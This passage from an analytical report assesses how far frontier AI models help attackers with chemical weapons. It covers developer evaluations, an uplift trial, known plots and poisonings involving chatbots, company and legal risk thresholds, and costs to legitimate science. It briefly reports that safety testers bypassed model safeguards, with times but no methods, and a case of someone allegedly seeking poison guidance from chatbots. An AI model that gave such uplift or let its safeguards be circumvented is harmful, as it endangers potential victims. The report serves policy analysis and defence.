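Anthropic gave more detail on chemistry in its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, released later in 2026. Reviewers rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 to 4. A 0 meant no help beyond textbooks and a simple web search, a 3 meant help like that of a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant help at the level of a world-leading expert. Two of the three chemistry reviewers found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. The biology reviewers' median score was 2.

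Two of the three chemists therefore seem to have found the model more useful than the typical biologist did. That would be surprising, given how much less testing chemistry gets, but three people are too few to support any conclusion. Their disagreement is more informative, because if specialists can form such different opinions of the same model, the result depends heavily on who reviews it and what they ask.

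Reviewers also noticed that the model sometimes got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, gave figures that turned out to be guesses, and dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught more of its errors. Anthropic does not report which of these mistakes occurred in chemistry, but a novice who trusted such advice when making a chemical could easily ruin a batch or poison himself.

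All five automated tests in the Mythos 5.1 card are biological, as was an exercise in which scientists worked with AI specialists on a crop disease. Anthropic nevertheless draws a single conclusion for chemistry and biology. It treats the model as possibly able to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1), but not as a substitute for the rare expertise needed to develop new ones (CB-2).

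A model can reach CB-1 on its biological abilities alone, so the label doesn't show that it could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Anthropic found the CB-2 decision "much less clear" for Claude Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but didn't specify whether this help would be with chemical weapons, biological weapons or both.

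Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 and reaches the same two conclusions. Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the corresponding part of its card under biological threats and quotes no result on chemical weapons.

The Mythos 5.2 results he does quote come from two team exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth metals. More than 80% of the participants in each thought they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The rare-earth exercise may have involved some chemistry, though of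 a kind far removed from weapons.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but wants to know what score would have changed Anthropic's mind. His complaint applies even more to chemistry, where Anthropic has published hardly any scores.

OpenAI and Google also combine chemistry with other fields. In July 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Google reported the next month that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together. Both companies have since released much stronger models, so these decisions are a poor guide to current abilities.

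### Why biology gets most of the attention

Developers mostly explain the imbalance by the difference in possible harm. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 stated that the company ran no chemical tests of its own because it prioritised biological risks. OpenAI likewise put biological tests first for ChatGPT Agent because, according to its system card, biological threats could be more severe. Anthropic has since added chemistry reviewers and now says it focuses on the chemical and biological risks with the most catastrophic consequences, which in practice still favours biology.

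This is a reasonable way to divide a limited budget, but if developers test chemistry less because they expect the harm to stay limited, a lack of alarming chemical results is not evidence that it will. The missing tests would also help estimate how many more people could carry out an attack.

The safeguards are also uneven across fields. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored conversations for chemical risks and blocked high-priority chemical weapons content that had no legitimate use. For Mythos 5.1, it also restricted some biology content that has legitimate uses but could be dangerous. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 as the public version of Mythos 5.2. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), described strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology but did not mention chemistry alongside them.

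Narrower rules for chemistry block fewer of the questions that industrial chemists, teachers and firefighters routinely ask about toxic substances, but they may also be easier to get around. AISI found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested. Its experts took 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours with another model released six months later. Safeguards on other subjects were often much weaker. AISI does not give a separate result for chemical weapons, so it isn't clear how far the safeguards on that subject share this weakness.

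People with an open-weight model can remove its safeguards altogether. In 2025 AISI, drawing on outside estimates, put such models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a developer that found a dangerous chemical ability in its newest model would have less than a year before people could download a model with a similar ability.

### A trial with 527 people

The most direct published evidence on chemical uplift comes from Amazon. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 people to plan fictional attacks that would cause at least 100 casualties. About 137 of them worked on chemical attacks. This group had taken at least one college-level chemistry course but had not finished a chemistry degree.

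Gupta and colleagues divided the participants into three groups. One planned with only a search engine, and another had an unreleased AI model from the start. The third planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second. The researchers could therefore measure separately how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one.

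Technical experts then judged the science, and specialists in terrorism or policing judged practical questions, such as whether the police would stop the plot. At least four experts rated each plan without knowing whether its author had used AI. The team counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the rating scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans.

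The model passed this test only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material. Revised chemical plans showed no technical improvement, but their operational improvement came close to the threshold. If this result holds up, AI may at first help attackers more with logistics and avoiding the police than with chemistry, which would be a problem for monitoring.

The experts judged the model's instruction to be at least as good as an expert's in 69% of the chemical plans, compared with 19% for biology. Surprisingly, people with this help still wrote chemical plans that were technically no better than those of people with a search engine. The internet may already have contained enough for a plan on paper, or the participants may have been unable to make good use of the model's answers. The results fit either explanation, but they show that expert-quality answers don't automatically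 make a novice more capable.

The experts gave the AI-assisted chemical plans about an 11% chance of delivering the agent, and about the same chance of causing mass casualties. Many real releases have hurt few people, so the chance of mass casualties should be clearly lower than the chance of delivery. The two estimates may come from different panels, but their similarity is a reason to treat them as rough impressions.

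Several limitations weaken the finding of no technical uplift. The organisers chose the agent and the target, so the trial could not show whether AI would help someone choose more effectively. Each chemistry group had about 45 people, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Amazon's models are also not among the strongest, and nobody carried out any of the plans.

This last limitation is unavoidable for attacks, but researchers could reduce it with the safe laboratory tasks that Karnofsky proposes. Amazon tested only planning, the stage where a chatbot should be most useful and where mistakes have no consequences.

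The results are also hard to compare. Gupta and colleagues point out that studies differ in whom they count as a novice, what they compare AI with and how they score the results. They cite a review that found that no developer's report met a proposed standard for describing chemical and biological tests. The table shows what the main sources have published on each field.

| Source | Chemistry | Biology |
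|---|---|---|
| AISI, models up to October 2025 | Knowledge and troubleshooting questions | The same, plus written laboratory instructions and a comparison trial |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Two reviewers, no scores | Expert reviews, two comparison trials and automated tests |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Three reviewers, one of whom gave a 0 | Expert reviews with a median score of 2, and five automated tests |
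| Gupta and colleagues | No technical uplift, some operational uplift | No material uplift |

### Plots and poisonings in which people used AI

In October 2026 the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published an analysis of twelve violent plots in which people had used AI chatbots. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* covers Europe and North America and concentrates on people who used AI to prepare an attack rather than the much larger number who use it to make or spread propaganda. The researchers had identified at least eleven plots involving chatbots since the beginning of 2025.

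The study's twelve cases are violent plots of all kinds, so twelve is only an upper limit on the number involving chemical weapons. The request in its title is about a bomb, which fits terrorists' long preference for explosives.

The twelve plots are also only the ones the researchers could find. Police do not publish everything they discover on a suspect's phone, and details can take months to emerge. In August 2026, for example, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack. They alleged that he had used AI, but they kept most of the details confidential.

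The study covers only Europe and North America, which leaves out some of the groups that might benefit most from AI. ICCT cites interviews by a Cambridge University project with members of Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria. They described using chatbots to make their explosives more powerful and improve their tactics, and one said they "use it a lot". ICCT does not mention chemical weapons in connection with these interviews, but insurgents' use of AI deserves more attention than the study can give it.

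In September 2026, police in Pakistan arrested a 17-year-old accused of trying to kill his father with poison, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Teenager in Pakistan arrested after allegedly using AI for poison guidance*. Investigators allege that he asked Claude and other chatbots about toxic substances and put one in his father's food. When his father survived, he allegedly asked Claude about a more dangerous plant toxin. The investigation was still under way when the newspaper reported the arrest.

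The police traced him using information from the FBI, including an email address linked to his Claude account. The Jerusalem Post does not explain how the FBI learned of his conversations. Since the records of an online service helped the police find him, AI companies are a possible source of warnings, alongside chemical suppliers.

It is much less clear whether AI made him more dangerous. An official described him as interested in chemistry, and he had already acquired several chemicals with ordinary uses. He could have found basic facts about poisons with a search engine. The failed attempt doesn't settle the question, because someone who fails with a chatbot's help might have failed sooner or given up without it.

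Developers also report misuse they detect themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. That wording doesn't establish that anyone was making a weapon. This case also concerns biology, but it shows that people with scientific training may seek help from AI too, while much of the testing concentrates on novices.

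### How the tests and the cases fit together

Testers usually try to find out the most a model can do, often by removing its safeguards and giving it to cooperative users. Police and companies learn only about what people chose to do and someone noticed. Test results and reports of misuse can therefore differ widely even if both are accurate. For example, a model might be able to give excellent advice on nerve agents, but either no attacker has asked for it or those who did have kept it secret.

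The tests and the cases also concern different crimes. Anthropic and Amazon test for attacks with many victims, while the Pakistani teenager allegedly wanted to kill one person. A model could become more useful to domestic poisoners without any change in its score on a mass-casualty test.

Known cases probably overrepresent careless people, who use online services under accounts that can be traced to them. A skilled group would be more likely to run a model on its own computers. The cases can also make AI look more important than it is. As more people use chatbots for everyday questions, more criminals' phones will contain conversations about their crimes, even if the answers made no difference.

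No known chemical attack has involved serious AI help. This is weak reassurance, because a plot can take years and the models that reviewers compare to knowledgeable specialists are only months old.

AI companies could narrow the gap between model tests and reports of misuse more easily than anyone else, because they see the requests that their safeguards block. They could publish how many of these requests concern chemical weapons, how many appear serious, and how many they refer to the police. The figures would not cover people who use open-weight models, and many requests would come from students, novelists and researchers. The figures would still give a first indication of whether attempts to get help with chemical weapons are rising, which test scores and a handful of arrests cannot show.

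## How developers, lawmakers and experts rank chemical risk

AI companies and lawmakers have had to decide how cautious to be about chemical weapons without waiting for better measurements. They have mostly set thresholds, which are levels of ability or harm at which a company must take further action. A threshold shows what worried the people who set it, and sometimes why, but it is poor evidence of how dangerous chemical weapons become with AI help. Anthropic, for one, acknowledges significant uncertainty about that danger.

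### What the companies' thresholds cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies the same two thresholds to chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons that have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", but Anthropic doesn't specify how many deaths that means.

Anthropic used to group radiological and nuclear weapons with chemical and biological ones. In a February 2026 risk report, it explained that it had set radiological and nuclear weapons aside for the time being because attackers' main difficulty with them is getting the materials, whereas knowledge can speed up chemical and biological work much more. This reasoning implies, surely correctly, that controls on materials stop fewer chemical attackers than nuclear ones.

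Anthropic limits CB-2 to novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. It cites an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from the pandemic. A chemical attacker would need thousands of very deadly releases to kill that many people. So although CB-2 nominally includes chemical weapons, only a biological weapon is likely to meet it.

The wording of CB-2 has also changed. In April 2026 it covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged that many models already did this in a literal sense, because they made such teams more productive. In May it revised the policy, which lowered the damage threshold but required much more help, since the model must now be able to stand in for scarce experts.

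In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic accepted that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift without meeting the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The old wording was flawed, but outsiders can't put much trust in a threshold that a company may rewrite as its models approach it. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, a critique of Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, encourages the company to work with third parties on independent risk assessments.

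OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has a single category for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Such a model must have strong safeguards in place before release. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI would stop developing the model until it had specified adequate safeguards. This upper threshold again mainly concerns disease. OpenAI's example is a threat comparable to a new pathogen in the most dangerous class recognised by US health authorities, and it warns of millions of deaths.

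According to a footnote in the framework, OpenAI uses the results of its biological tests as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but ordinary at biology could therefore avoid a High rating. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that it is also unclear whether a model has to help 0.01% of novices or all of them to be rated High. For chemical weapons, that could be the difference between a handful of new potential attackers and a very large number.

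The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it by giving attackers with low or medium resources enough help to add to expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm depends on how many attacks succeed and how bad each one is, so the threshold could in principle cover a series of smaller chemical attacks. However, it gives no figure for what is severe.

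Companies respond to these thresholds with broadly similar safeguards. They train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they filter conversations and protect the models from theft. Anthropic also vets users who need exemptions from its filters, and pays outsiders up to $45,000 for a new method of bypassing the filters on many questions. In February 2026, however, it judged these methods on eight questions, all about biology.

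Anthropic also assumes in its planning that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, because biological weapons take a long time to make. The company is less confident in its safeguards if shorter conversations provide real help. Some chemical projects may be quicker, since Aum's chemist made his first sarin within weeks. A company that uses the same threshold for chemical and biological weapons may therefore not have tested its chemical safeguards as thoroughly as its biological ones.

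The same imbalance appeared when Anthropic investigated a serious failure of its blocking filters. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 outside contractors exchanged 133 million messages with its models. A later review found no clearly concerning misuse, but according to The Next Web, it looked for harmful biological content, so it is less reassuring about chemistry. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

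### An attack like Tokyo's under each rule

Lawmakers have been more willing than companies to use numerical thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk partly by scale. To meet that definition, a model must be foreseeably able to contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The law specifically includes expert-level help with a chemical weapon.

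New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured. Later amendments lowered it to 50, the same as California's threshold. The law takes effect in January 2027.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including whether a model makes an attack much easier or much worse. The code sets no minimum number of casualties for these risks, and a company must report a serious incident if its model contributes to even one death.

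OpenAI explains how it complies with the Californian and European rules in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework describes severe harm as including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and does not mention serious injuries. OpenAI may still count injuries, since the figures are only examples, but the omission matters because chemical weapons often injure many more people than they kill.

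The 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway shows how much these differences matter. It killed 14 people and, by the Danzig team's estimate, seriously injured a few hundred. The table shows only whether the harm was large enough, assuming that an AI model had materially helped the attackers.

| Standard | Level of harm | Would Tokyo reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Yes, because of the injuries |
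| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same | Yes, because of the injuries |
| EU code of practice | No minimum | Yes |
| OpenAI's compliance document | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses | Not by the number of deaths |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No |
| Anthropic's CB-1 | "Catastrophic", with no number | Unclear |
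| Anthropic's CB-2 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | No |
| Google's framework | "Severe", with no number | Unclear |

Whether the Tokyo attack would meet the state laws' thresholds depends on how people count injuries. One count found only 54 severe injuries. That is just enough to meet California's threshold, but even with all the deaths added, the total would have fallen short of New York's original threshold.

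Anthropic's tests give some idea of what it means by a catastrophic chemical attack. For Claude Mythos Preview, it asked chemistry reviewers to consider events worse than the deadliest known terrorist attacks, with more than 3,000 casualties. The Tokyo attack killed far fewer people than that, but it was large enough if "casualties" includes everyone who received compensation for an injury. Biology reviewers considered events much worse than COVID-19, so Anthropic already applies very different scales to the two fields under its shared thresholds.

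The casualty figures in the state laws and in OpenAI's two documents are far below what is usually meant by a global catastrophe. In 2008 the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggested that 10,000 deaths would be too few to qualify and 10 million would be enough. The Tokyo sarin attack would have had to be about 700,000 times deadlier to kill 10 million people. Reaching that toll would take more than 450 disasters like Bhopal, even using the highest estimate of about 22,000 deaths there.

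A low threshold of harm does not always lead to strict rules. California's law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it doesn't stop them from releasing a model that could help with a chemical attack. OpenAI's promise to stop development is much stronger, but it applies only at a level of harm that chemical weapons are unlikely to reach. Chemical risk therefore has a large effect on what companies must disclose but very little on whether they stop development.

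### Whether pandemics should come first

Anthropic explains in its February report why it prioritises pandemics. One biological attack could do so much damage that the expected harm is large even if attempts are rare. AI could also fill gaps in knowledge and skill that now stop people from carrying one out. A chemical attacker, by contrast, would probably need many smaller attacks to cause catastrophic harm, and the authorities would have chances to detect the campaign before then.

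This containment argument works only if the attacks come one after another, and it depends on what counts as a catastrophe. In its policy, Anthropic uses the word for harms such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. It deals separately, in other documents, with California's definition, which a single attack like Tokyo's would meet.

The report is also somewhat inconsistent. Anthropic prioritises chemical and biological weapons together, partly because robust defences are hard to build and there may be no early warning, but a few paragraphs later it expects chemical attacks to give warning. The first passage may have been mainly about biological weapons, but if so, it overstates how hard it is to defend against chemical weapons.

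*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar case for worrying less about both kinds of weapon. It argues that small-scale misuse will probably happen and attract attention before large-scale misuse does, and that the developer can then withdraw the model. That is a reasonable hope for a model on a company's own servers, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

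*The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026), a TIME opinion piece, most directly challenges the decision to put pandemics first. Rebecca Hersman used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson specialises in biosecurity. They welcome the attention to pandemics but think AI companies focus too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and too little on states, organised groups, chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that don't spread between people.

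Hersman and Nelson claim that developers neglect likelier attacks and that biological tests are a poor proxy for chemical ones. START's database supports them on frequency, since most of its events involve chemicals. But many of those attackers used acid or tear gas, and AI would have added little to what they could do. Developers have good reason to consider how much their models change the danger as well as how common an attack is, so a likelier attack does not automatically deserve more of their attention.

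Their criticism of biological tests is harder to answer. Making sarin involves different steps from growing a virus, so success or failure at one need not predict the other. The little evidence since then supports the criticism. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reported that chemistry reviewers rated the model's help at or near the level of a specialist, higher than the median rating from biology reviewers. In Amazon's trial, experts also judged the model's instruction much better for chemical plans than for biological ones. In both cases, a developer that looked only at biology would probably have underestimated the model's help with chemistry.

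Anthropic's June report also partly addresses the complaint that companies publish no detail about chemical tests. It included a trial in which seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three others had only the internet. The group was tiny, but the trial shows that developers can run separate chemical tests and still treat pandemics as the larger danger.

Hersman and Nelson doubt that companies can assess these threats alone, because companies lack classified intelligence about who is trying to build weapons. Governments lack the companies' knowledge of their models and data on suspicious users. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which staff with security clearances would combine the information from both sides. This could reveal plots that neither side would notice alone, particularly plots by organised groups. However, the public could not check the conclusions, so the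 partnerships would not replace the independent assessments that Anthropic's critics want.

### What restrictions cost legitimate science

People who ask about poisons are often trying to protect others from them. Toxicologists work out safe exposure limits and look for treatments, and drug researchers sometimes develop medicines from toxic substances. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that researchers developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom.

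Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with filters that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In August 2026 it narrowed the filters, which cut the number of biology questions diverted in its tests by about 85%. Most of the questions the original filters caught were therefore harmless enough for Anthropic to allow. The company had knowingly diverted harmless questions so that people could use the model for other subjects sooner.

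Even after the change, Fable 5 diverted requests about toxicology and molecular design, which are as much chemistry as biology. Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, but did not estimate how much research this would delay. The less capable model that received the diverted requests could still help with some of the work, so counting those requests would overstate the loss.

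Exemptions reduce the burden on people who can get them. In February 2026, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exempt users. Anthropic's other exemptions, apart from a product for people with US security clearances, covered only a few hundred users in all. Anthropic has since introduced a verification programme for life scientists. A large company can easily assign someone to handle an application, but a small laboratory or a university in a poor country may find it harder.

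Restrictions could slow work on antidotes and detectors, weakening the defences society would need if the restrictions failed. Blocking help with nerve agents can still be reasonable, because those agents have so few peaceful uses that legitimate users lose almost nothing. They lose much more when a company also blocks general questions about how toxic molecules work.

### How long the adaptation buffer lasts

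People who prefer adaptation usually object to these drawbacks and add that restrictions cannot be enforced on open-weight models. Toner was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous AI abilities from terrorists indefinitely by controlling chips, model files and model behaviour. She would instead use the adaptation buffer, the delay before an ability spreads, to build defences.

The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability. Developers can lengthen it by delaying the ability's spread, for instance by keeping their newest models on their own servers, and researchers can lengthen it by learning to predict the ability earlier. Toner therefore supports some restriction, as long as it is limited and people use the extra time. She adds that many supporters of stricter controls, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two, which is close to her own position.

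Early prediction depends on testing. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because developers' biological tests had given a warning. She did not discuss chemical weapons. If developers judge chemical risk by biological results, they may recognise a dangerous chemical ability months late, leaving everyone else less time to prepare.

Estimates of how quickly open-weight models catch up concern general ability, not chemistry:

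| Estimate | Lag | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Four to eight months | General ability, from outside estimates |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | About three months on average | An index of general ability that combines many tests |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Up to about a year | Time until a model on one consumer graphics card matches the best models on general tests |

Toner roughly estimated that the step from a world-class computing cluster to a laptop would take a couple of years, so the buffer may be shorter than she assumed. The lag in chemistry could also be different. It would be longer if developers of open-weight models removed dangerous chemistry from their training data, and shorter if someone found a way to make existing models much more capable, which Toner warns could suddenly end a buffer.

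Applied to chemistry, these estimates leave little time to prepare. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help novices make known weapons. With a lag of three to eight months, a similar open-weight model would have appeared between August 2025 and January 2026. Reviewers rated Mythos 5's chemical help near specialist level, and the same lag would put an open-weight equivalent between September 2026 and February 2027. These dates are rough, and Anthropic's 2025 decision was a precaution based mainly on biology. But anyone planning chemical defences should assume that much of the time before open-weight models catch up has already passed.

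Most chemical defences do not require new research. Suppliers already know how to question a customer and hospitals know how to keep a poisoned patient breathing, whereas a new pathogen might require a new vaccine. The next table is a rough judgement of what governments and companies could do quickly.

| Defence | Possible within a year | Likely to take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier checks | Finish the OPCW's guidelines for small sellers and give them somewhere to report suspicious orders | Reach small sellers in most countries |
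| Remote laboratories | Check customers and review unusual requests | Agree on common international rules |
| National laws | Pass bills that governments have already drafted | Fill the known or possible gaps in 62 countries |
| International inspections | Cover the OPCW's shortfall of about €21 million | Hire data specialists and digitise declarations |
| Emergency care | Put antidotes in more ambulances and train crews to recognise poisoning | Add intensive care beds and staff, especially in poorer countries |

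Supplier checks and ambulance training are the best places to start if time is short, because they can help even against people who already have a capable model. National laws take longer but matter a great deal. The countries with the weakest laws also tend to have the least emergency care, and they will have no more time to prepare than other countries.

The buffer helps only if governments act during it. The United States has instead let its security programme for chemical sites lapse and fallen behind on its OPCW dues. Congress could address both without new technology, and without settling whether chemical weapons or pandemics are the greater danger.
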